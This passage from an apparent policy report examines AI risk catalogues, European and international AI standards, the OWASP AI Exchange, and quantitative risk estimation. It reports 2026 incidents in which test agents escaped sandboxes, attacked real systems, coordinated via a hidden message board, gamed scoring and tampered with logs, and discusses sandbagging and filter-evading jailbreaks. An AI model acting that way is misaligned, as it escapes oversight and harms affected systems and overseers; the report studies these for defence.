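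ISO/IEC 23894 went through this process a year after its publication. CEN approved it on 12 February 2024 "without any modification", according to CEN and CENELEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2024), and added only a European foreword and a notice of endorsement. The national bodies of 34 countries then had until August 2024 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The same seven risk sources became part of the national standards of all 34. Adopting the text unchanged is efficient, but it gave JTC 21 no chance to add an eighth source. Anyone who wants a catalogue entry in a standard adopted this way has to persuade SC 42 before the text is final.

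ISO/IEC 42001 took longer, with the Irish edition, NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), published on 2 April 2026 and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), on 7 May. NSAI reminds buyers that adoption alone does not bring the presumption of conformity, which depends on citation in the Official Journal.

JTC 21 has chosen to write its own text where the Act requires something the international standards were not designed to provide. In autumn 2022, SC 42 set up a group to consider which of JTC 21's projects the two committees could develop together (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ETUC reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined joint work on both risk and trustworthiness and had approved a proposal for its own quality-management standard. The decision on risk is understandable, because the Act concerns harm to people, not an organisation's objectives. A joint text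 would also have needed the support of countries that have no such law.

The drawback is that Europe will have two standards on AI risk that define "risk" differently, so companies could reasonably be unsure which one to follow. The same working group of JTC 21 is responsible for both the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 and the draft of prEN 18228. For a high-risk system under the Act, companies should follow prEN 18228 once it is finished and cited.

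The two committees still cooperate on other subjects. They and an IEC subcommittee plan joint ballots on a series of documents about AI and functional safety, which concerns whether safety-related equipment works when needed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists how to apply the cooperation agreements with CEN and CENELEC among the challenges it has "successfully resolved", but it describes the resolution as continuing collaboration and discussions.

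Lists of risk sources may be easier to share than whole standards. JTC 21 is planning its own checklist of AI risks, and a description of how training data can be flawed applies whether the concern is a company's objectives or a job applicant's rights. If both committees drew these descriptions from one public catalogue, they could agree on the facts while keeping their different definitions of risk.

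## The OWASP AI Exchange: one text contributed to two standards bodies

AI security is the best-documented case of two standards bodies drawing on one public catalogue. The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It has contributed text to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security threats, and to prEN 18282, the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It is harder to establish how much of that text the standards kept.

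### Who writes and reviews the Exchange

Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the company Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in 2022 and is still its lead editor. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange has over 300 pages and more than 170 authors. The project's contributors page names only 83 people, so many of the authors have presumably written little.

Anyone can suggest a change through GitHub, a website for editing shared files, but people who want to become authors must apply and pass a screening. The OWASP AI Exchange guidelines require contributors to disclose any connection they have to a tool or article they cite and to label substantial use of AI. They do not set a minimum number of reviewers or require a vote, so a paragraph in the Exchange may have had much less scrutiny than one in a published standard.

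The AI Exchange can be updated faster than a formal standard. One contributor has already added the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the Exchange's section on isolating AI agents. ISO/IEC 27090 came out three months after the break-in but probably doesn't mention it, because its final draft dates from June.

### How the Exchange links threats to controls

The Exchange sorts threats by how and when an attacker acts. *Development-time threats* affect the data or the model before release. *Input threats* occur through use of the model, for example when someone types instructions that override the developer's. The third group consists of other attacks on a running system, such as breaking into a server to steal the model.

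A matrix then lists 18 kinds of threat. These are three of its rows, slightly reworded:

| What the attack damages | Where the attacker gets in | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the model's behaviour | The development environment | Poisoning of training data |
| Integrity of the model's behaviour | Use of the running model | Instructions hidden in a document the model reads |
| Confidentiality of the model | A break-in to the running system | Theft of the model |

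A companion chart, the "periodic table", lists the controls for each threat. The more than 50 controls fall into four groups: managing security, making models resilient, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting damage. The AI Standards Lab catalogue does not link measures to risks, so a committee can find the relevant defences much faster in the Exchange.

### From poisoned data to a clause in a standard

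In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data to change how a model behaves. For instance, someone with access to the old summaries used to fine-tune the hiring tool could alter them so that the tool describes certain applicants unfairly.

The company's first defence is ordinary security: restricting who can change the summaries and keeping them apart from other systems. If it buys data, it also needs to vet the supplier. It can check the data's quality before training and use training methods that make a model less sensitive to a few bad examples. Since these measures may fail, it should keep testing the finished tool and have a person oversee its results. The Exchange warns that many controls are expensive, and that changes to the training process can make a model less accurate.

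CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) groups defences against data poisoning under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The headings come from the AI Act, which requires such measures against several named attacks. Restricting access to the summaries would go under "prevent", and human oversight probably under "control". None of the Exchange's four groups corresponds to "resolve", so a drafter could not copy the groups unchanged.

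The word "control" also has different meanings in the two texts. In the Exchange it means any countermeasure, but in the European draft it means only a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack. A crosswalk should mark the Exchange's term as broader.

The draft takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and records its changes to the wording. The two standards therefore share some text, whether or not it came from the Exchange.

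### Seventy pages to each standard

OWASP AI Exchange reports contributing 70 pages to each standard. The two projects have moved at different speeds:

| | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | SC 27, on information security | JTC 21, Working Group 5 |
| Start of work | 2022 | 2 October 2024 |
| Draft for public comment | April 2025, 46 pages | May 2026, 57 pages |
| Status in early December 2026 | Published on 14 October 2026 | No enquiry result public |
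| Purpose | Guidance for any organisation | Support for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements |

ISO/IEC (2026) describe the published standard as information to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats, so it is voluntary. The European standard, once cited, would give organisations that follow it the presumption of conformity. DIN took comments on the draft until 15 July. The forecast publication date is 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic unless CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote.

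Both drafts are shorter than the 70 pages OWASP contributed. The international draft has 46 pages, so even if all of it came from OWASP, about a third of the contribution would be missing, assuming pages of similar length. The committees must therefore have condensed the material or left much of it out.

### How much rests on OWASP's own account

Van der Veer's slides for a February 2024 talk, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, described the Exchange's content as "adopted verbatim" by JTC 21. The project to write prEN 18282 did not formally begin until that October, so the claim can refer only to an earlier working document.

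A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), he told OWASP's board that the working group had approved the European text and that it had gone out for consultation on 7 February. But the public enquiry did not open until May 2026. In the meantime, the European Commission had found problems in JTC 21's drafts, and the experts may have rewritten a great deal.

There is little outside confirmation. SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025) repeats that the Exchange's content feeds into both standards, but SANS, a security training organisation, is OWASP's partner and was announcing their joint project. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor ISO appears to have publicly confirmed the page counts. The foreword of prEN 18282 credits only the working group, but this is normal for a European standard, so it is weak evidence either way.

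There is better evidence that people from the Exchange took part. The Exchange credits Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug with mapping its content to other standards. Her StandICT.eu page, *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug*, lists her project to convene JTC 21's cybersecurity group. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts. The Exchange also credits 17 people with reviewing the European draft in summer 2026. Nine of them are based in the United States, whose national body does not vote on the draft.

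The content of ISO/IEC 27090 is also consistent with OWASP's account. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent description, reports that the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning and model theft. An annex maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages, much as the Exchange's matrix does. But security researchers widely use these categories, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

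There is therefore good evidence that OWASP took part, but OWASP is almost the only source for how much text it supplied and how much the committees kept. Someone could check by comparing the published ISO/IEC 27090 with a version of the Exchange from before April 2025. A later version would be less reliable because the Exchange's roadmap also includes bringing research done for the European standard back into the guide, so shared text could have come from either the Exchange or the standards work.

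### The liaison and the founder

Before 2024, OWASP's influence on the European standard depended on van der Veer, who represented the Netherlands in the working group. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024), a message to OWASP's board, he recalled that some participants had not taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation.

OWASP applied in January 2024 to become a *liaison organisation*, an outside body that may contribute to a committee's work. The national members approved the application in a six-week vote. For about $700 per working group per year, OWASP can read the group's documents, attend its meetings and submit text, but it cannot vote. Colleagues could now attend in van der Veer's place, and he expected the group to stop seeing the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

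JTC 21 has 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, although OWASP calls its own liaison partnership "unique". DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, also obtained this status. Under CEN's criteria, a consortium with recognised expertise in a relevant technical field can qualify as a *Liaison Organization*, so a group that maintains a catalogue of general-purpose AI risks could plausibly qualify.

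No European standard for general-purpose models is under way, but such a group could help with JTC 21's planned checklist of AI risks. The committee can also draw on expertise on societal harm, because FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has signed an agreement to contribute its research.

The position of the Exchange's founder, Van der Veer, is harder to reproduce. He works on ISO/IEC 27090 and co-edits the European standard, so he knows what each committee needs and can explain the Exchange's text in person. Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab had a similar role in JTC 21, but there is no public evidence that he had one in the international work on generative AI.

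A drawback of relying on one person is that agreement between the Exchange and the two standards is not independent. Reviewers who have never worked on the Exchange would therefore be especially valuable.

### Whether deception and societal harm could follow

The Exchange's text and the AI Standards Lab catalogue are both free to copy, so licensing would not stop a similar transfer for general-purpose AI risks, but the subject matter is a bigger obstacle.

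Security specialists shared a vocabulary before they turned to AI. For example, prEN 18282 takes the terms "attack", "confidentiality", "integrity" and "availability" from an existing ISO/IEC standard. The AI Act names data poisoning and several other attacks, which gave the committee a list of topics and a reason to want outside help.

Deception, by contrast, has no agreed meaning. In the Exchange, "deceptive reasoning" means that an AI agent's plan looks sound but rests on steps that have been manipulated, often by an attacker. The Code of Practice also counts it as deception when a model notices a test and deliberately does badly, with no attacker involved. Under its charter, the Exchange focuses on threats *to* AI systems and covers threats *by* AI systems only when they result from an attack, so most of the deception that the Code covers is outside the Exchange's scope.

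A standard may be able to reuse a measure from the Exchange even if it can't reuse the accompanying definition. For example, the Exchange suggests comparing an agent's stated reasoning with its actions. This could reveal some deception whatever its cause, although a deceptive model would pass if it gave an innocent explanation for an innocent-looking action. A committee could copy the description of this check now and define deception later.

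Societal harm fits the Exchange's format worst. In an example from the AI Standards Lab, many firms' similar models all sell at once and cause a market crash. Most columns of the matrix would be empty for this case, because it involves no attacker or break-in and no single developer has a control that would prevent the crash. ISO27001security makes a related criticism of ISO/IEC 27090, that it focuses on attacks that worry a system's owner rather than harm to users or third parties. A committee working on societal harm would need entries that name the people affected and the regulators or groups of companies able to act.

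Theft of model weights is the general-purpose AI risk most likely to enter standards in the same way, because the Exchange and both standards already cover model theft. Deception and societal harm would first need agreed terms.

### MOSAIC and the problem of too much guidance

The shared vocabulary has limits even in security. prEN 18282 defines "risk" as the AI Act does, in terms of harm, and separately defines "cybersecurity risk" in terms of loss or disruption from an incident. ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has its own AI security standard, EN 304 223, so a company selling a high-risk system in Europe could end up comparing three documents on the same subject.

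On 21 April 2026, seven organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to deal with this fragmentation. They met in Arlington, Virginia, at a forum that the OWASP AI Exchange convened with SANS. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names the other founding participants as NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

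MOSAIC's members plan to tell one another what they are working on and to agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". They do not plan to write another framework. The Exchange has also supplied a shared taxonomy, in effect a large crosswalk, that links terms and controls in the participants' documents. It is built on an open-source platform called OpenCRE and was in a test version when the group formed.

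The announcement attributes security incidents to conflicting guidance, but its figures do not establish this. It cites a SANS survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, but teams can lack skills even when guidance is consistent. The more modest complaint, that practitioners get different answers from sources they respect, is easier to believe.

CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC are not among the founding participants, so definitions that MOSAIC agrees on will reach their standards only if someone brings them to the committees. For now, van der Veer is the most likely person to do that.

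## Which risks and measures the lists miss

Nobody has a complete list of AI risks to check the others against, so researchers have looked for gaps by comparing lists with developers' documents, with news reports of harm and with one another. One can also look for risks that a catalogue describes without including a measure for them, and check an old catalogue against later events.

### Developers' documents and recorded incidents

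*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with those in the MIT repository and with harms in the AI Incident Database. The developers' risks come from *model cards*, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. The researchers found sections on subjects such as bias, misuse and safety in 64,116 of the 461,181 cards on the platform in July 2024. Only 9,668 of those cards contained any real information about risks.

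The researchers used GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, which gave 37,401 mentions. The model agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. Removing duplicates left a catalogue of 2,863 risks. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into MIT's seven domains, agreeing with a human on 84% of a sample of 50. They used the same method to sort 869 incidents, which the AI Incident Database had compiled from 4,406 news reports by January 2025.

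| Domain | Developers | Researchers (MIT repository) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and AI system failures (two domains) | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

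Developers mostly wrote about problems they could see while testing a model, such as biased or inaccurate outputs. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation also made up a smaller share of the risks researchers raised than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues call these gaps blind spots among the experts.

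That claim is too strong for the researchers' 17% on malicious use, which is not far below 22%. The shares in each column also have to add up to 100%, so a group that writes a lot about bias will have a smaller share for fraud even if it describes fraud well. The developers' column also counts all 37,401 mentions, including copies. If thousands of people adapt a popular model and copy its card, one warning about bias counts thousands of times. Rao and colleagues justify counting copies by noting that the same harm can appear in several news reports, but the incident database groups such reports into a single incident.

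The study's examples show another kind of gap, where a list's entry is too vague to use. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". This warning arguably covers the deepfake videos that criminals have used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, but a reader couldn't tell from it whom to protect or how.

Incident data also has gaps. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit news reports, so it usually includes a harm only if journalists have covered it. Growing inequality seldom produces a single newsworthy event. This is one reason Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to study such harms, even though they make up a small share of incidents.

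Even the company responsible for an incident can miss it for months. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of one of its models had broken into outside systems that January. News-based databases could not have included the case before then. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. If companies published these logs, catalogue writers would have much better evidence than the news provides.

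### Lists compared with one another

Comparing lists can reveal risks that some include and others omit. Multi-agent risk and the welfare and rights of AI systems are especially rare subjects in the MIT repository. Only 7% of its 74 source documents, or about five, discuss multi-agent risk. In the personal newsletter *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, akesha puts the share discussing AI welfare at 3%, or about two documents. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) had already described AI welfare and rights as underrepresented in the repository's first version.

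The lists rarely cover AI welfare or multi-agent risks, probably for different reasons. The AI Standards Lab's definition of harm excludes harm to an AI system, so a committee that wanted to include AI welfare would have to change the definition before adding an entry. Multi-agent risks already fit the definition, so the many documents that omit them seem to do so by oversight or because they predate the widespread use of agents.

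Coverage figures also depend on which documents the researchers included. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the first version attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. After MIT added 31 documents, those shares changed to 42% and 38%.

Comparing documents with one another cannot reveal a risk that they all omit. A larger and more varied sample makes a shared omission less likely. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), for example, describes how MIT researchers and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of risk, industries and stages of the AI life cycle.

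For measures, MIT's database of 831 entries from 13 documents shows a similar imbalance. These are its two largest subcategories and its five smallest:

| Kind of measure | Entries | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Environmental impact management | 11 | 5 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
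| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 3 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

The top two categories make up 30% of the database and the bottom five less than 6%. The last column shows how many documents mention each category, which helps to distinguish topics that are covered briefly from those that are neglected. More than half of the documents mention whistleblowers, so that category may have few entries only because the recommendation takes few words. Only three documents cover ways to manage conflicts of interest, such as arrangements that let a company's leaders put safety before profit.

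The AI Standards Lab catalogue has no measure for protecting whistleblowers, though it describes how competition can lead companies to cut corners on safety evaluations. An employee worried about such shortcuts might need that protection.

The 13 documents are mainly about companies that develop or deploy the most capable models. MIT points out that regulators, buyers, users and affected communities get less coverage. An employer that buys a hiring tool could therefore carry out relatively few of the measures in the database.

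### Evaluation risks without matching measures

The people who wrote the AI Standards Lab catalogue noticed a gap in it themselves. On their poster, Gipiškis and colleagues report a general lack of measures for the risk sources involved in evaluating general-purpose models. This is surprising at first, because the catalogue's chapter on evaluations has 26 risk sources and 27 measures. A count by subject makes the shortage easier to see:

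| Part of the chapter | Risk sources | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluations | 7 | 3 |
| Benchmarking | 10 | 12 |
| Red teaming | 0 | 4 |
| Auditing | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability and explainability | 6 | 6 |

Many of the measures, such as benchmarking and red teaming, are ways of evaluating a model. They can reveal a dangerous ability but do not necessarily correct a flaw in another test. The catalogue is strongest on leaked benchmark questions, for which it lists several specific remedies.

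The lists cover general evaluations less well, with seven risk sources and three measures. The measures are to test more often as models grow, to have an AI model judge outputs, and to have two models debate an answer in front of a judge. The last two are experimental, and two of the risk sources are weaknesses of AI judges. None of the measures helps with another of the seven risk sources, that evaluators may test the human values that are easiest to measure and neglect more important ones.

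The shortage matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in seven of them with no false alarms. The companies release the other 93 models, including three dangerous ones whose test results look the same as those of the other 90. Running more tests with the same weakness would not help. A company cannot undo the release of a dangerous model if it has published the model's weights.

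Gipiškis and colleagues regard such false negatives as one of the greatest challenges in risk assessment. One especially difficult case is a model that deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous abilities. The catalogue suggests benchmarks that measure whether a model can recognise a test. A high score would give reason to distrust the model's other results, but it would not show what the model can do.

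*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also questions whether risk lists lead to measurement or "stop at the catalog". It says the MIT repository maps risks but does not provide a way to measure them. One exception it names is AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that turns the categories of a risk taxonomy into tests. Most entries in the catalogues have no such test, so a company can record that it has considered a risk without having measured it.

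### The agent incidents of 2026

In two sets of incidents in 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests acted on real systems outside the tests. These incidents provide a way to check what the AI Standards Lab wrote in 2024.

The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents also worked together for days to trick the scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs. Axios reports that they formed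 a hierarchy, with one agent assigning jobs to others, and that about 700 joined the attack.

In the four cases Anthropic assessed in September, each agent worked alone. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Some models disregarded or misread evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

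Much of this was already in the catalogue:

| What happened in 2026 | What the 2024 catalogue contains |
|---|---|
| Agents got out of a test environment | An entry on AI systems bypassing a sandbox |
| Agents reached networks they were not supposed to reach | An entry on unintended outbound communication, and measures that restrict network access |
| Agents tried to manipulate their scores | Entries on specification gaming and on tampering with rewards or measurements |
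| Tests before release gave no warning | Entries on the limited coverage of evaluations |
| Models treated real systems as simulated | Entries on the opposite mistake or on awareness in general |
| Many agents organised themselves | A few passing mentions |

The gap in the fifth row is subtle because the catalogue does cover situational awareness, but its entries are mainly about a model that realises it is being tested and behaves better as a result. At Anthropic, the danger came from models that kept behaving as if they were in a test when they were not. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps in its tests probably remain.

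The sixth row shows a larger gap. The finance entry mentions that AI agents in the same environment can have problems with coordination and security. A monitoring measure suggests filters to stop two copies of a model from colluding. An appendix outside the catalogue treats cooperation with other AI systems as a level of autonomy. None of these would lead a reader to expect hundreds of agents to divide up an attack.

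Gipiškis and colleagues had the material to write an entry on multi-agent failures. At least five of their evaluation and attack entries cite a 2024 paper by Anwar and others on the challenges of making language models safe, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists multi-agent safety failures among that paper's subjects. The omission therefore resulted from the team's selection, not a lack of research. More recent lists cover multi-agent risks better. For example, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing risks from agents.

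It is less clear that the missing multi-agent entry would have prevented anything. The catalogue's measure on least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs, would restrict an agent's communication with both companies and other agents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The entry might have helped more with monitoring, since a company that watches each agent separately can miss what a group is doing.

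This test is also fairly easy for the catalogue to pass, because matching an entry to an event afterwards is easier than predicting the event from the entry. Vaguer entries would have matched even more. Both sets of incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how well the catalogue covers other risks, such as disinformation. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and matching those to the catalogue would be a fairer test.

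### How the lists keep up with new risks

A catalogue can also miss a risk simply because it is old. The main lists have very different arrangements for updating:

| Type of list | Example | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dated paper | AI Standards Lab catalogue | Published in October 2024 and revised that November |
| Versioned database | MIT risk repository | Four versions between August 2024 and December 2025 |
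| Continuously edited guide | OWASP AI Exchange | Frequent changes, including one about the Hugging Face break-in |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 23894 | Published in 2023, with no new edition in sight |

A published paper doesn't change, so everyone who cites it means the same text, but a committee has to find out for itself which entries are obsolete. The description of bow-tie analysis will probably still be accurate in ten years, while the entry on weapons needed checking within months.

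A versioned database should combine stability with regular updates, but its versions can be far apart and slow to include older work. No successor to the December 2025 version of the MIT repository appears to be public, and Golpayegani and colleagues still used that version's figure of 74 frameworks in October 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the December version was the first to include the paper by Anwar and others and a 2023 British government paper.

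Version numbers help only if people record which version they used. Rao and colleagues compared their model cards with 967 risks from 43 documents in the MIT repository. The repository's first version had 43 documents and 777 risks, and the second added 13 documents and about 300 risks. These figures don't show which version the researchers used or whether they left something out.

A continuously edited guide can respond fastest, but a passage may change after a committee has copied it. The committee can deal with this by saving a dated copy. The guide's lighter review is harder to make up for, because careful review takes time and is part of why formal standards are slow.

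A standard that refers providers to a separate list of risks should name a dated version of that list. The list's maintainers could give each entry a review date, with an early date for any claim about what current models can do.

### The reply that a catalogue is only a starting point

Gipiškis and colleagues could fairly answer most of these criticisms by noting that their paper presents the entries as a starting point for discovering more risk sources. Relying on the catalogue is harder to defend this way, because its users may not look for risk sources beyond those it lists.

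The Hugging Face model cards are a discouraging precedent. The platform's template asks people to describe a model's risks and, like the lists, is meant to start them thinking. Rao and colleagues found that 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had kept the request and left it unanswered. Many of the rest had copied their text from another card. Most people who upload models have no legal duty to look for risks, so companies that have to comply with the AI Act may be more thorough, though a company in a hurry also has a reason to copy a list and go no further.

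*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out separate criteria for rating how AI companies cover known risks and how they search for new ones. Under these criteria, a company should cover the main risks in the literature and have a process for finding others. When open-ended red teaming reveals a new risk, the company should analyse how that risk could lead to harm. A standard could similarly require a provider to record how it searched for risks beyond those listed and what it found. An auditor could then check whether the provider had searched, but could not prove that the search was good enough.

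There seems to be no published experiment on whether a catalogue helps people find risks that are not in it. Researchers could run one fairly easily by asking several teams to analyse the same product, giving the catalogue to half of them, and counting the unlisted risks each team finds. The teams with the catalogue might find more because the entries give them ideas, or fewer because they feel finished when they reach the last one.

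## From a list to a safety decision

A small company might train a language model and want to let customers fine-tune it for their own chatbots. If its staff go through the AI Standards Lab catalogue and mark every entry that applies, they will know much more about what could go wrong, but they still won't be able to decide from the list alone whether to release the model.

Gipiškis and colleagues describe a process for reaching that decision. The provider identifies risk sources, chooses measures, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds measures or changes the model, then assesses it again. Monitoring continues after release. The catalogue supports some of these steps much better than others:

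| Step | What the catalogue contains |
|---|---|
| Identify risk sources | 109 entries for use as a checklist |
| Choose measures | 83 descriptions, without advice on when to use them |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Methods such as risk matrices, but no estimates |
| Judge whether that risk is acceptable | No acceptance criteria |
| Release the model or hold it back | Several release strategies |
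| Monitor the model after release | Ways to watch for new abilities, uses and problems |

### What the checklist contributes

The company's staff might already know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The catalogue also lists several related risks that they could easily miss. A fine-tuned model may gain abilities that its developer never saw. Someone may have poisoned the data a customer uses. The model may get worse at tasks it used to do well. If the company publishes the weights, criminals can adapt the model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, and the company can't withdraw it.

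Gipiškis and colleagues argue for checklists on the grounds that people overlook things. Safety engineers assume this will happen, so they combine several safeguards, including lists of known risk sources and specialists who know about past incidents. A checklist is one of the less time-consuming safeguards. At half an hour per entry, one person could consider all 109 risk sources in about 55 hours.

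Suppose the company is most worried about fraud. Criminals could sign up as customers, fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and use it to write scam messages. The catalogue describes several measures that might help, such as filtering requests and answers, checking customers' identities, and releasing the model gradually. The company still has to find out how much each measure would reduce the risk.

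### Estimating the remaining risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into three parts: how often someone sets the events in motion, how probable it is that they run their course, and how much harm results. The company could apply this to fraud with the following figures, which are invented:

- Criminals ask for 1,000 scam messages a year.
- Each request has a 10% chance of getting past the company's filters.
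- Each message has a 5% chance of cheating someone.
- Each victim loses €2,000.

Expected loss per year = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €10,000

With no filters, the expected loss would be €100,000. This is also a rough estimate for publishing the weights, since anyone could then run the model on their own computer without the company's filters. The loss from publishing would probably be higher, because more criminals would use a model that nobody monitors.

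Many companies would use a risk matrix instead, a grid that combines scores for likelihood and severity. In the catalogue's example, likelihood runs from 1 (below 1%) to 5 (above 90%), and severity runs from 1 (a mild inconvenience) to 5 (a death, or damage above $10 million). Multiplying the two scores gives a priority. A matrix is quick to fill in, but it gives an unlikely death (1 × 5) the same priority as a near-certain inconvenience (5 × 1). It also gives a disaster that kills thousands the same severity score as a single death.

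Finding good numbers is the larger difficulty. Fraud has a history of recorded losses, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that data on rare and very severe events may be sparse or absent. Companies may then need expert judgement, and researchers have barely explored its limits in this field. The catalogue describes one way to collect expert judgements, the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports using this technique for cyberattacks, and also trying language models in place of the experts because human panels are hard to scale.

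Leading AI companies have done little of this in public. Their safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for model capabilities, which cover only the source of a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer 9% for its risk-modelling methodology and finds minimal detail on how that developer determines severity and probability.

### Why two 90% measures may not stop 99%

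The 10% in the company's estimate could describe a single filter on customers' requests. If the company adds a second filter, on the model's answers, that also stops 90% of scam messages, the share that gets through both will be 1% only if the two filters fail independently.

| How the filters fail | Missed by the request filter | Missed by both filters | Stopped in total | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
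| Independently | 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 99% | €1,000 |
| Partly together | 100 of 1,000 | 50 | 95% | €5,000 |
| Always together | 100 of 1,000 | 100 | 90% | €10,000 |

The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(request filter fails) × P(answer filter fails, given that the request filter failed)

The last term is 10% if the filters fail independently and 100% if they always fail together, in which case the second filter adds no protection.

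Both filters will probably miss some of the same requests. Criminals can write a request in Morse code, or in a language that is rare in the training data, and have the model answer in it too. Both filters may then fail to recognise the text. Filters trained on the same examples probably have the same gaps. People trying to get past the filters will also look for these gaps, so the overlap may be larger in practice than in a random test.

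The company can measure the overlap by sending the same test requests through both filters and counting how many get past both. It could also add a measure that works differently, such as identity checks. If these deter enough criminals to cut the requests from 1,000 to 200, the expected loss falls to €2,000 even if the filters always fail together.

*Defence in depth* is the use of several layers of protection, whose independence matters more than their number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, recommends this approach because every individual safeguard has flaws.

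### Evidence on how well the measures work

The company would struggle to replace its invented 90% with a real figure. According to the 2026 report, there is little evidence on how well safeguards perform across the many ways people use these models, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

An update to the previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would still fail against about half of the attackers who tried ten times. The company's filters let through 10%, so by the same calculation about 65% of criminals who rephrased a request ten times would succeed at least once.

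Developers report that the success rate of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text a model reads, fell between May 2024 and August 2025. Newer models may do better still. But researchers keep finding new attacks, and one project collected more than 60,000 that succeeded against leading models.

The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. The 2026 report says that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose useful abilities. This filtering seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour. It might therefore help keep dangerous biology out of a model, but a scam message takes only ordinary persuasive writing, which the company can hardly remove from the data.

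The catalogue labels safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning as "Experimental". Major developers have since begun to use some such techniques. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability even after adversarial fine-tuning. Other researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Both results can be true, since it is probably easier to make a model stop refusing than to teach it a new dangerous skill.

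### What counts as acceptable

Suppose the company accepts an expected loss of up to €5,000 a year from scams. The model passes if its two filters fail independently and fails if they always fail together, so the decision depends on how often the filters fail together, which many companies would never measure. Adding identity checks brings the estimate below the limit in either case. But if the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five, the company should aim for €1,000, much as engineers make critical bolts several times stronger than they expect to need.

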